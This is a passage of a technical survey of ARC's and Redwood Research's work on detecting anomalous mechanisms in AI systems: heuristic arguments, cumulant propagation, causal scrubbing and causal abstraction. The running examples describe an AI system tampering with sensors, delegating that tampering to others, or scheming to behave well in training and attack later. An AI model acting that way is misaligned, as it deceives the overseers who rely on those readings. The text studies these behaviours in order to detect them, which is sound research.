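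A researcher who runs experiments on detectors answers that a reason can be true without being a sufficient explanation. "The model is pursuing power" does not explain why it helps on one day and attacks on another. A sufficient explanation must also cover why the model thinks this particular output will serve its aims, including whether it believes it can succeed now. During the attack the model believes it can succeed, which it never believed in training, so the explanation has changed.

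This answer replaces a vague description with a testable requirement that an explanation be detailed enough to account for the output. But harmless cases also involve new beliefs. Explaining why the vault's system builds its own nanobots requires mentioning its belief that the robber has some, which it never held on the trusted data. Xu acknowledged that his treatment of the day-50 model has the same weakness. Requiring more detail catches the schemer, but it also flags the defender unless something else determines which new beliefs matter.

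### Where the histories of two sensors meet

Christiano and Xu's main proposal for telling a new defence from tampering is to use a second sensor. Christiano thought the problem couldn't be fixed with only a camera. The absence of a robber, the safety of the diamond and the light entering the lens all lie on the same causal path to the picture, and the picture alone isn't enough to identify the one the owners care about.

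Now put the diamond on a pressure plate, which reports whether anything has disturbed it. One can trace the causes of the camera's reading and the plate's reading backwards until the two histories meet. If nobody tries to steal the diamond, they meet at "the diamond is safe". They also meet there if a defence stops the robber, however strange the defence is. If the robber tampers with each sensor separately, they do not. (Because one is working backwards, the first meeting point is the latest common cause in time. Earlier ones, such as the absence of a robber, lie further back.)

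Xu gives a numerical example. Suppose the diamond is present in half of the trusted cases and both sensors report it correctly. Each sensor is on half of the time, so if they were independent, both would be on in 25% of cases. Instead, both are on in 50%, because the diamond's presence determines both readings. A correlation can't be measured from a single new case, so the detector looks for the reason both sensors are on in that case.

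The detector looks for an explanation that accounts for nearly all of the agreement between the sensors on the trusted data and for each sensor's reading in the new case. If some such explanation does not account for both sensors being on together, the detector flags the case. An explanation consists of separate links, and it accounts for the joint reading only if it includes a link to that reading. Xu admitted that it sounds absurd to explain each reading but not the joint one, since if each sensor is on then both are. Which parts an explanation may leave out depends on ARC's work on heuristic arguments.

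He illustrated the method with five levers that cost $1 each to pull. The first three together build a wall that stops a robber, the fourth turns on the first sensor, and the fifth turns on the second. Both sensors will be on if the system spends $3 on the wall or $2 on tampering, so a search for the cheapest plan will choose tampering.

If the system builds the wall, any explanation of the first sensor's reading has to include the wall stopping the robber, which keeps the diamond safe. The explanation must also include the link from a safe diamond to both sensors together, because without it the agreement in the trusted data would be unexplained. Together, these links explain why both sensors are on, so the detector accepts the plan. If the system pulls the fourth and fifth levers, the explanation must include a link from each lever to its sensor, but it can leave out the link from the two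 faults to the joint reading. Suppose each sensor has a false reading once in 1,000 trusted cases, independently of the other. Both then have false readings at the same time in only one case in a million, so an explanation that leaves out this coincidence explains the trusted data almost as well. But it doesn't explain the joint reading in the new case, so the detector flags the plan.

Filan suggested a rival common cause. If the system is good at getting what it wants, then "the system wants it to look as if the diamond is there" predicts both readings, and both trace back to the system's intention. Xu conceded that this sounded like a valid mechanism and that he found the area confusing. But he replied that wanting a result does not by itself produce it, so the explanation must also include the separate steps of manipulating one sensor and then the other. He thought the question was simpler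 for a model that predicts but does not act.

The reply may be right, but it stipulates how detailed an explanation must be instead of deriving this. The method gives the answer Xu wanted only if explanations must include the details of what the system did. In some tampering, the sensor readings also have a physical common cause. Suppose the robber leaves a fake with the diamond's appearance and weight. The sensors' agreement on the trusted data can be explained by "an object that looks and weighs like the diamond is on the plate" or by "the object that was on the plate has stayed there". The fake fits only the first description, so the detector accepts it if that description is used as the common cause. Christiano expected real situations to supply many more relationships that would help identify the right event. A sensor that tested the object's chemistry, for example, would expose a glass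 fake.

Filan also asked about improvements to the sensors. An AI system that keeps people healthy and alert will make the people watching the cameras better at their job, which could change how much their judgements agree. Xu wasn't sure whether the method would flag this. He suggested adding sensors gradually and collecting new trusted data each time. For example, people could use the five old cameras to check the cases on which a sixth is introduced. The system would ignore the sixth camera until that was done.

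Christiano thought the method looked plausible for the simple kinds of explanation ARC was then studying, but he had mostly put it aside until ARC knew more about how explanations work. Xu said the main risk was that talk of "the normal reason" and "any reason" might not make sense at all.

### Half-finished tampering

In a related proposal, the detector could use the predictor to estimate what would happen if the system took only some of its proposed actions. If the plan was to defend the diamond, the robber may get away with the diamond, and all the sensors will show that it is gone. Partly completed tampering may instead leave one sensor showing a diamond and another showing an empty pedestal, so inconsistent readings would be a sign of tampering.

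The levers show the difference. There are eight ways to pull some, all or none of the first three levers. Only pulling all three builds the wall, and then both sensors are on. In the other seven cases, the robber takes the diamond and both sensors are off, so the sensors always match. There are four ways to set the fourth and fifth levers, and in two of them one sensor is on and the other is off.

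This test doesn't need a description of the normal mechanism, and it gives the right answer for a defence that nobody has seen before. In the nanobot case, half a swarm might fail to save the diamond, but the cameras would still all show the diamond going to the same place. The former ARC researcher thought the idea was clever and might be useful in some cases, but he had several objections.

One concern is the amount of work, since a plan with 50 separate actions has more than a quadrillion subsets. He was not very worried about this, because an efficient search might find the revealing subsets without trying every one.

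Delegated tampering is more serious. Suppose the system plans to hire a crew, or build another AI system, to tamper with everything. If it takes that one action, all the sensors show a diamond, and if it doesn't, they all show that the diamond has gone, so no part of the plan gives inconsistent readings. ARC's discussion of protecting sensors offers a partial answer. People could watch the system's actions closely for this kind of delegation, and could ask friendly AI systems to organise a defence in the same way, although training such systems raises its own problems. ARC recommends against rejecting an approach too early because of outside agents, since other measures can often deal with them, but accepts that a full solution must eventually cover them.

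Another answer is to remove parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. The explanation for a successful tampering plan would include "the crew tampers with the camera" and "the crew tampers with the plate", and removing either one gives inconsistent readings. But the explanation for an honest defence also has many parts, including that gravity stays constant. The former ARC researcher had no idea what the readings would be if that part were removed. A pressure plate depends on gravity in a way that a camera does not, so the readings might well disagree even though the diamond was safe. To avoid this, the detector would need a rule for which parts it may remove, and that rule again depends on how the explanation divides the computation.

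The test can also flag an honest system when someone else is doing the tampering. Suppose a robber plans to steal the diamond and fake both readings, and the system stops the robber and guards both sensors. If we remove the actions that stop the robber and guard the plate, but keep the one that guards the camera, the robber takes the diamond and fakes the plate's reading. The camera shows an empty pedestal, so the readings disagree and the detector treats the defence as tampering. According to the former researcher, ARC recognised this weakness and had no solution. He also thought the whole idea was only loosely connected to ARC's work on explanations, and that ARC had adopted it after realising its original plan could not handle unfamiliar events.

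### What a definition has to do

These cases give a set of requirements for any definition of an anomalous mechanism. It should:

- fix the grain in advance, by a rule that does not depend on anyone's judgement about the new case;
- give a verdict on a single new output, using only the model and the trusted data;
- count a successful defence as normal even when its methods are new, and tampering as anomalous even when every reading is the same;
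- count a scheming model's attack as anomalous without doing the same for every new belief or date;
- give the right verdict when the system delegates its tampering to others, and when an honest system is protecting its sensors from someone else.

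## Can a reason be defined as part of a heuristic argument?

ARC's candidate definition treats a mechanism as part of an argument. Suppose a model behaves well on all the trusted data. An argument that makes this unsurprising would have many steps, each pointing to some fact about the weights or the inputs. If the steps that account for the trusted data also account for a new output, that output happened for the normal reason. In 2023, Xu told Filan that what he means by "mechanism" is closely related to this kind of argument, although he later said, "I don't really know what I mean by mechanism".

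Proof is too demanding a standard here, since nobody expects to prove that the weights of a large network make predicted diamonds stay put. Testing is too weak. A circuit that outputs 1 on 1,000 random inputs almost certainly outputs 1 on most inputs, but the test doesn't reveal what in the circuit causes this. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) looked for arguments that work forward from the structure of a computation, as proofs do, but end in a best guess that later arguments can revise.

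### Independent until an argument says otherwise

Their starting rule concerns two quantities, X and Y, that may or may not be related. Someone who knows the average of each, written E[X] and E[Y], but nothing about how they are related, should guess that the average of the product is the product of the averages:

E[XY] ≈ E[X] E[Y]

We keep this guess until we have an argument that X and Y are linked. Christiano and colleagues call this default the presumption of independence, and credit the mathematician Terence Tao with essentially the same rule.

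Twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, are an example. Up to a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime (ln is the natural logarithm). If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true for about one number in ln²N, so there should be roughly N/ln²N pairs of twin primes below N. That figure grows without limit, so the argument predicts infinitely many twin primes, which nobody has proved. Further arguments adjust the estimate. For example, if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%.

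The same reasoning would predict, with 100% probability, infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The probabilities in these arguments allow for chance, but not for an unnoticed link.

The same kind of revision explains why Xu's two sensors are both on in half of the trusted cases, not a quarter. Let D be 1 when the diamond is there and 0 when it isn't, which gives D a variance of ½ × ½ = ¼. Let C be the camera reading and P the pressure-plate reading. Under the presumption of independence, E[CP], the share of cases in which both sensors are on, is estimated at ¼. We then revise this estimate by noting that both sensors report D, so their covariance, E[CP] − E[C]E[P], must equal the variance of D. The new estimate is ¼ + ¼ = ½, which is correct. The argument has a single link, from the variance of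 D to the covariance of the sensors.

A heuristic estimator would be a program that does this in general. It would take a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments, and return a best guess in the light of those arguments. It is the counterpart of a program that checks proofs, and like a proof checker it would not have to find the arguments itself. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties it should have:

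- it estimates a constant as that constant;
- its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates;
- a proof that a quantity isn't negative stops the estimate from being negative;
- irrelevant arguments make no difference;
- repeating or reordering arguments makes no difference;
- it presumes independence when no argument suggests a link.

They could state the fourth and sixth properties only informally, because "irrelevant" and "suggests a link" have no exact definition. They knew of no estimator with all six.

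They did not require every argument to improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and the initial estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 moves the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid argument has made the estimate worse. Someone who picks arguments to mislead can usually succeed.

### From one layer to the next

To estimate a network's average output in this way, one has to carry the estimates through every step of the computation. The 2022 paper develops a method for arithmetic circuits, which combine random inputs by addition and multiplication. Take two independent inputs, z₁ and z₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a circuit that computes

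(z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂)

The first factor has mean 0 and the second has mean 1, so using only the means gives an estimate of 0 × 1 = 0 for the product. But z₂ appears in both factors, so their covariance is the variance of z₂, which is 1. Adding the covariance to the estimate gives the exact value, 1.

Covariance propagation repeats this calculation throughout the circuit. It computes each new number's mean, variance and covariances with earlier numbers from the statistics it already has. Pairwise covariances aren't enough for multiplication, because the covariance between a product and another number depends on how that number and the two factors vary together. The method therefore assumes that the numbers jointly follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

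Cumulant propagation extends the method to relations among larger groups of numbers. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the covariance. The third is the part of a three-way relation that the means and covariances don't explain, and higher cumulants continue the pattern. The presumption of independence now means treating any untracked cumulant as zero by default.

A layer of a neural network typically takes weighted sums of the previous layer's activations and then applies a nonlinear step, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The means and covariances of the sums can be calculated exactly from those of the previous activations. The nonlinear step is harder because its average output depends on the whole distribution. For example, if a weighted sum is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, its average after negative values are replaced with zero is about 0.40, whereas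 applying the same step to the mean gives 0. Cumulant propagation estimates the cumulants after this step and uses them to estimate those of the next layer, continuing until the output.

In a simplified version of the method, an argument is a list of the pairs of numbers whose covariances are worth tracking, because tracking every covariance in a large circuit takes a long time. All other covariances count as zero. Combining two arguments gives a longer list, and part of an argument is a shorter list. A detector needs an exact definition like this one, which specifies what it means to keep some reasons and leave out others.

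Unfortunately, the estimates that come out can be impossible. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and Y has a covariance of 0.9 with both X and Z. If the argument doesn't mention the covariance of X and Z, the method takes it to be zero. The estimated average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2

A square can't have a negative average. In this case, X and Z are both closely tied to Y, so 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 is a more reasonable default for their covariance, and it raises the estimate to 0.42. But the same failure occurs with higher cumulants, and Christiano and colleagues knew of no remedy there that avoided an exponential increase in computing time. They concluded that cumulant propagation has all the properties on their list except respect for proofs. They also reported that tracking more cumulants improved their estimates in practice, but did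 not publish the experiments.

### How much of an output do the normal reasons capture?

To judge a single case, a detector needs more than an estimate of the model's average output. As Christiano put it for the Alignment Research Center, it has to find how much of f(x\*) − E[f], the new output's deviation from the trusted average, comes from the normal reasons. Running the model gives f(x\*), so the difficulty is in dividing the deviation among the reasons.

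This is easy if f is a sum of unrelated parts. Let f = A + B, where A is the model's ordinary calculation and B is the output of a hidden branch. Suppose that on the trusted data, A has a variance of 4, B has a variance of 0.01, and their covariance is zero. The variance of f is then 4.01, and A accounts for 99.75% of it.

Take two new inputs on which f is 6 above its average. On the first, A is 6 above its average and B is at its average, so the normal reason captures the whole deviation. On the second, A is 0.5 above its average and B supplies the other 5.5, so the normal reason captures only a twelfth of the deviation. A detector should flag the second input, even though the outputs are identical.

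If B never changes on the trusted data, its variance is zero and it explains none of the variation in f. Any change in B on a new input then counts as unexplained. This approach would therefore catch the model that waits until day 50, but it would also flag a harmless new year.

Real networks also multiply quantities together, and then there is no obvious way to divide the deviation between them. If f = AB, and A and B are independent with mean 0, then f is zero whenever either of them is at its average, so no part of a deviation belongs to A or B alone. Christiano described what he wanted as a nonlinear form of attribution. In 2022, ARC was working on the special case of detecting backdoor attacks on models for which covariance propagation accurately predicts the variance on the training data.

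### The worst-case rule

Even with a way to divide the credit, the owners would not know which reasons are good. The explanation of why the diamond appears safe may include tampering, even if no trusted case involved any, because tampering could still have had some small probability on the trusted distribution. Christiano's rule gets round this by considering every set of reasons that might be the good ones:

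1. Find an explanation for why the diamond often appears safe on the trusted data.
2. Choose a small number ε that is larger than the share of this behaviour that could be due to tampering or any other bad reason.
3. Call a set of reasons from the explanation "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the trusted data.
4. For a new input, find the plausibly good set that explains the behaviour least well. If it fails to explain it, flag the input.

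The bad reasons together account for less than ε of the trusted behaviour, so the good reasons account for more than 1 − ε. The set of all good reasons is therefore plausibly good, even though nobody knows which set it is. If every plausibly good set explains the new output, then the good reasons explain it too.

Suppose the diamond can appear safe for four reasons. Exactly one applies in each case, and their shares of the trusted cases are 0.60, 0.30, 0.099 and 0.001. With ε = 0.005, a plausibly good set has to cover at least 0.995 of the cases.

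| Reason for the new output | Share of trusted cases | Share the other three cover | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.40 | Accept |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.70 | Accept |
| Third | 0.099 | 0.901 | Accept |
| Fourth | 0.001 | 0.999 | Flag |

Only the set of all four reasons and the set of the first three are plausibly good. Both include the first three reasons, so the rule accepts any output that one of those explains. The rule flags an output due to the fourth reason, because the set of the first three doesn't explain it. The fourth reason may be harmless, but the owners can't rule out that it is tampering.

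When each case has one reason, the rule flags every reason whose share is ε or less. A larger ε is safer but causes more false positives. With ε = 0.1, the rule would also flag the third reason, and it would flag about 10% of ordinary cases. With ε = 0.0005, it would accept all four reasons, which is correct only if the owners know that bad reasons account for less than one trusted case in 2,000.

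Now suppose that there are 1,000 equally common reasons instead of four, each with a share of 0.001, and that ε is still 0.005. Any 995 of them form a plausibly good set. Whichever reason explains a new output, some plausibly good set leaves it out, so the rule flags every input, including inputs exactly like the trusted ones. (Christiano's own example was the billion kinds of object permanence.)

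Besides a smaller ε, Christiano suggested having the AI system produce a range of plans whose reasons occur about as often as they did on the trusted data. In the example, a plausibly good set leaves out at most five of the 1,000 reasons, so it would explain at least 99.5% of the plans. If the system relied on a single reason for all its plans, some plausibly good set would explain none of them. This approach helps when the system can offer many plans, but not when the owners have to judge a single unexpected event.

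The two examples could also describe the same model. If we split the first reason, which has a share of 0.60, into 600 equally common varieties, every one of them becomes suspect. Merging all 1,000 reasons into one instead makes every case normal. The rule therefore gives a definite answer only once we have some other way to decide how finely to divide the reasons.

### Reasons as terms in a sum

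The rule also fails if a "set of reasons" can be any way of sorting inputs into explained and unexplained. If the builder can train any classifier to do the sorting, one option is a classifier that accepts every input except x\*. It counts as plausibly good because it accepts all of the trusted data. Such a classifier exists for every new input, so the rule would flag them all. Christiano wrote that choosing among reasons has to be more like picking terms from a sum.

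A term in a sum affects many inputs at once. Dropping the reason "the camera receives light from the diamond" to leave x\* unexplained also leaves every trusted case that depends on it unexplained. If those cases make up 60% of the trusted data, the remaining reasons are no longer plausibly good. The rule can accept x\* only because the same reason also explains so many trusted cases.

An explanation needs separate terms for combinations. In one of Christiano's toy problems, a program draws lines, circles and squares, and a detector reports when there is a square near the centre of the picture. Usually it fires because the program drew a square, but occasionally four separate lines happen to fall in the right places. Each line may be ordinary, since many trusted pictures contain lines, and only the combination is rare. If an explanation lists the four lines but has no separate term for their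 combination, the rule has no term it can drop.

Requiring a sum isn't enough, because the same sum can be written in many ways. For any function g, A + B equals (A − g) + (B + g). If g equals A on x\* and is zero on every other input, then A − g matches A on the trusted data but contributes nothing on x\*. In effect, this choice of terms brings back the free classifier. Preventing this requires taking the terms from the explanation, under a rule that doesn't allow special exceptions for x\*. A definition of "sub-explanation", Christiano's word for a selection of the mechanisms in an explanation, therefore depends on a definition of "explanation".

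### Choosing between explanations

Trying every input is one way to explain why a circuit always outputs 1. With 20 binary inputs, that takes just over a million checks. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues accepted this as a valid explanation but considered it a bad one. It leaves unexplained why a million separate checks all came out the same way.

A detector with such an explanation would have the same problem as one with 1,000 equal reasons. If the explanation simply lists 1,000 trusted cases, each case is its own reason, and the rule flags everything. So a good explanation has to be short as well as accurate. Christiano and colleagues proposed, as a first rough attempt, to score an explanation by

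log Ẽ(φ, π) − |π|

Here φ is the behaviour, π is the explanation, Ẽ(φ, π) is the estimated probability of the behaviour given the explanation, and |π| is the explanation's length. A longer explanation scores better only if it makes the behaviour sufficiently less surprising.

This could give a rule, fixed before anyone sees the new case, for how finely to divide the reasons. But they thought this exact formula was unreasonable, because some steps in an argument are much more surprising than others of the same length. A short explanation may also not be the one the owners need, because the shortest description of what is on the plate may also fit a fake diamond.

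A behaviour can also have two good explanations. Christiano and colleagues note that a claim of the form "A or B" often has two, each sufficient on its own. Suppose that in every trusted case the vault has a locked door and a guard, either of which would protect the diamond. One day the guard is away ill. An explanation that mentions only the guard covers all of the trusted data but not this case, so the worst-case rule flags this case even though the door is locked as usual. The example with four reasons avoided this problem by assuming that only one reason applies at a time.

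In its post on explaining model behaviours, ARC called its notion of explanation informal and conceded that an explanation that seems right to people might not be a valid heuristic argument in the sense its method requires. For example, a researcher might find the part of a network that represents a person standing in front of the camera but still lack an argument that a heuristic estimator could use. If ARC had a formal definition and a program to check explanations, finding an explanation would become a well-defined search problem, though perhaps a very hard one.

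### Later conditions on estimators and reasons

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) later argued in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, an estimator might be asked for the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no other information, the estimate for each digit is 4.5, so the estimate for the sum is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, and proofs of all 20 digits bring it to the true value, 78. But before seeing the first proof, the estimator should expect its next estimate to be 90, because if it expected a higher or lower figure, it should already have changed its estimate.

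They wrote this condition, which they call iterated estimation, as

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

where G is the estimator, Y is the quantity, Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is any part of that set. A second condition, error orthogonality, requires the error in an estimate to be uncorrelated with any estimate based on the same arguments or fewer, as far as the estimator can tell.

Both conditions concern how a set of arguments relates to its parts, which a theory of sub-explanations has to describe. In ordinary statistics, a similar condition makes the total variance equal the variance of the estimate plus the variance of its error. A heuristic version could help define the shares in the worst-case rule. But an estimator might satisfy iterated estimation trivially, by treating questions about its own estimates as a special case. Christiano and colleagues therefore also studied a condition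 on actual errors, averaged over a range of problems. For one of their two test problems, they proved that even finding a linear estimator that meets such a condition is #P-hard, so computer scientists do not expect any efficient method to exist.

According to the no-coincidence principle, if a computation does something that is wildly improbable under simple heuristic reasoning, there is a structural reason for it. Winer's examples for the Alignment Research Center in 2026 include a circuit of random reversible steps that leaves every input unchanged, and a trained network whose behaviour is far from what one would estimate for a network with random weights. Under the principle, simple heuristic arguments can fail, but a better argument then explains the failure.

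The 2022 paper offers some informal evidence from mathematics. In 1853, Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than 1 when divided by 4. As far as Christiano and colleagues knew, nobody recognised a heuristic argument for this until many decades later. They believed that mathematicians have found adequate explanations for most well-studied patterns like this. They also sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warned against taking this figure too seriously, since they relied only on their own judgement of which arguments were convincing.

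A computational version of the principle also has to limit the size of the reason, because otherwise a list of every input would always count as one. This limit makes the principle more useful for a detector, which can't use an explanation too long to check. But even if every surprising behaviour has a short reason, it may have several, and the principle provides no way to divide a reason into parts or to tell when it covers a new case. Winer reported that ARC did not completely understand how to write down the structure in a trained network or how an estimator should use it, and that it did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

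The matching sampling principle, a standard for estimators, is the claim that for any network architecture and any desired precision, some mechanistic method can estimate the average output at least as well as running the network on random inputs, on average over networks with random weights. ARC has an algorithm based on cumulant propagation that does better than sampling for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network. This makes part of the programme testable, but only for the average outputs of networks with random weights, which trained networks don't have.

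The principle also relies on the word "mechanistic", which Winer said ARC cannot clearly define. His clearest example is a sum over all the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, in which a number counts as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and the results add up to 40. Sampling treats the checked numbers as representative, so it estimates the average over all the numbers as 40/1,000 = 0.04. A mechanistic estimator leaves the unchecked numbers at their default of zero, so it estimates 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. Both use the same 1,000 results, so whether an estimate is mechanistic depends on the inference rather than the data.

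A detector can't avoid sampling, because its trusted data are a sample. Nobody can work out from a model's weights how often people ask it for help with homework. Winer's rough answer was that it is safe to learn about the world from samples, because training has shaped the model's weights to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, but hasn't shaped the world that way. The detector's builder may therefore use trusted inputs to learn what inputs are like, but has to work out from the weights what the model does with them. Winer made an exception for data that someone has deliberately poisoned.

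## Can a mechanism be defined by its causal structure?

A mechanism can also be defined by which parts of a network affect its output, a definition that needs no heuristic estimator. For example, a toy version of the SmartVault's predictor first computes which of three states the room will be in: the diamond is safe, a robber has taken it and put a screen in front of the camera, or a robber has taken it and left the pedestal bare. It then computes the camera image, which is the same for the first two states.

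Suppose the trusted data contain no screens. Someone who studies the predictor on these data can trace the steps that lead from the actions to "safe" or "bare", and from there to the picture. The network has other parts, but they never affect the picture on these data. When a robber puts up a screen, one of those other parts changes the picture, so the traced steps no longer account for it.

The traced steps form a subgraph, a selection of the network's computing steps and the connections between them. Under this definition, the normal mechanism is a subgraph that accounts for the output on the trusted data, and an output is anomalous if something outside the subgraph affects it. The detector needs only a list of the steps in the subgraph, not an interpretation of what they mean.

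In a real network, every part produces some numbers on every input, so the definition needs a test of whether a part matters. It also needs to specify what counts as a part. According to the survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), researchers who discuss mechanisms in neural networks often don't define the basic causal units that make up a mechanism.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed testing a hypothesis about a network by replacing activations. The hypothesis consists of a graph of the network's computing steps, a simpler graph of what some of those steps compute, and a list of which steps correspond. Under the hypothesis, any step of the network with no counterpart in the simpler graph does not matter.

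Take a network that receives three numbers and answers yes or no. The hypothesis is that step A checks whether the first number is above 3, step B checks whether the second is, and step D answers yes if either check succeeds. A further step, C, and the third number supposedly make no difference. The test on the input (5, 6, 7) runs as follows:

1. Start from the output. The hypothesis says that D's answer is yes, so pick another input at random for which it also says yes, such as (8, 0, 4).
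2. Move back to the steps that feed D. On (8, 0, 4), A should say yes and B should say no. Take A's activation from an input whose first number is above 3, and B's from an input whose second number is not.
3. Take C's activation from any input at random. Do the same for the numbers that feed into A and B but supposedly don't matter there.
4. Run the rest of the network on this patchwork and record how well it performs.

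The researcher repeats this many times and averages the results. If the hypothesis is right, performance should hardly change. Redwood reports performance on a scale where 100% is the original model's performance and 0% is the performance after randomly shuffling the correct answers. Redwood uses activations from real inputs because setting a step to zero, or to its average, can give the network values it would not normally receive.

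Redwood Research used the method to test three claims about how a small network checks whether brackets balance. The first and second together recovered 88% of performance, the first and third 84%, and all three 72%. More specific hypotheses allow more replacements, and the most specific one combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

They also studied how a two-layer language model continues repeated text, for example by predicting B after A if "AB" appeared earlier. A simple hypothesis recovered only 35% of performance, but one that allowed information to flow along more paths recovered 86%.

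To turn causal scrubbing into an anomaly test, the builder looks for a hypothesis that preserves performance on the trusted data. For each new input, the detector draws replacement activations from the trusted data and flags the input if performance drops much more than usual.

The earlier program approves an invoice if it matches its order or comes from supplier 40718. If that supplier never appears in the trusted data, a hypothesis that includes only the match check will recover 100% of performance. When an invoice from 40718 arrives with no matching order, the test keeps the "no match" result but replaces the supplier check's result with the one from a random trusted invoice, which came from another supplier. The altered program rejects the invoice and the real one approves it, so the detector flags it. A record-breaking invoice that matches its order is not flagged, because both versions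 approve it.

Networks rarely have explanations this clean. If the best hypothesis recovers 86% of performance, the detector has to allow a lot of unexplained behaviour on ordinary inputs, so it could miss an anomaly. One of the method's authors wrote a few months later that he didn't really know what such percentages meant. An explanation with a score like this might be mostly right, or it might be too incomplete to be useful.

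The test also needs suitable replacements. If some property of the new input matters under the hypothesis, and no trusted input has that property, there is nothing to swap in. The builder must then decide whether to flag the input just for being new.

### A false hypothesis that beats the model

A hypothesis can pass the test and still be wrong. Redwood's researchers showed this with a game in which a model receives a number and must predict the last binary digit of its hash, a scrambled version of the number that the model can't compute. Half the rounds are easy and half are hard, and the model can distinguish them.

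| Round | Correct guess | Wrong guess | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Hard | 10 | −20 | 0 |

The model's guesses are right half the time. Guessing earns an average of 0.5 points in an easy round and loses 5 in a hard one, so the best policy is to guess in easy rounds and say "I don't know" in hard ones. A model that does this averages 0.25 points per round.

The hypothesis that the model guesses in easy rounds and gives the correct answer in hard ones is false. Its graph has only an input and an output, so the test replaces each input with a random one that has the same answer under the hypothesis.

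For a hard round whose correct answer is 1, half of the possible replacements are other hard rounds, in which the model says "I don't know" and scores 0. The other half are easy rounds in which the model guesses 1, which is correct for the original hard round and scores 10. The average score for hard rounds therefore rises from 0 to 5.

In easy rounds, half the guesses turn into "I don't know", and the average falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Overall, the altered model averages 2.625 points, more than ten times the real model's score. The hypothesis contains the correct answers, which reach the model through the choice of replacements.

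Rejecting every hypothesis that scores better than the model would still miss some bad ones, because a hypothesis might use smuggled information to make up for something important that it leaves out, and so score close to 100%. A hypothesis can also gain points unfairly by ignoring parts of the network. Some networks contain parts that suppress a rule of thumb where it would fail. These parts only hurt performance on inputs where the rule works, so a hypothesis that ignores them looks better than it should.

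Redwood Research suggested letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis. If an addition changes the score considerably, the hypothesis has left out something important. This would deal with the known counterexamples, but it requires a way to combine two hypotheses. Redwood's researchers had no method for cases where the two hypotheses divide the network into incompatible graphs, and they reported that ARC had worked on much the same problem without solving it.

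### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing swaps activations that a hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same. Researchers can also swap activations it treats as different, and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. This is the usual test in causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully represents a more complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find understandable algorithms inside neural networks.

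Suppose a language model is given a sentence saying that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to fill in the name "Juana". A candidate algorithm first works out whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. To test whether the model uses this algorithm, a researcher also runs it on a sentence in which the person named first is the giver, then copies the activations thought to encode the giver's position into the run about Juana and Kristi. If the model uses the algorithm, it should now output "Kristi". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the model's output matches the algorithm's.

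A fact like this may be spread over many activations, so researchers apply an invertible transformation, called an alignment map, make the swap in the new coordinates, and then transform back. They usually train the map to maximize agreement, and often allow only rotations because they assume that networks store facts as directions in activation space.

Someone also has to propose the algorithm. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss the actual causal structure. An automatic detector would have to search for a hypothesis itself and need a rule for choosing among those that pass.

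### How many explanations fit one network?

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted the explanations of networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. A network can build XOR from simpler logical steps in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1.

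The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning subgraphs that compute the right answers on their own, and found 85 perfect ones. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logical step, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might be. Both algorithms had placements that passed every swap test, 159 in total.

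As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to four tasks.

These networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently. They also tested a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network must have at least 3,209.

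Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation, and they doubted that one extra node was a good reason to reject a completely different account. Published circuits for language models are not always the smallest available either. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* examined six, and for two of them, removing 20% of the connections made little difference to how well the circuit matched the model.

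Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result about alignment maps. If the map can be any invertible function, then under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task. The assumptions are that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- no layer loses information about the input;
- some setting of each layer's activations can produce any given output;
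- the network has enough room to hold the algorithm's steps in order;
- the network gives the right answers.

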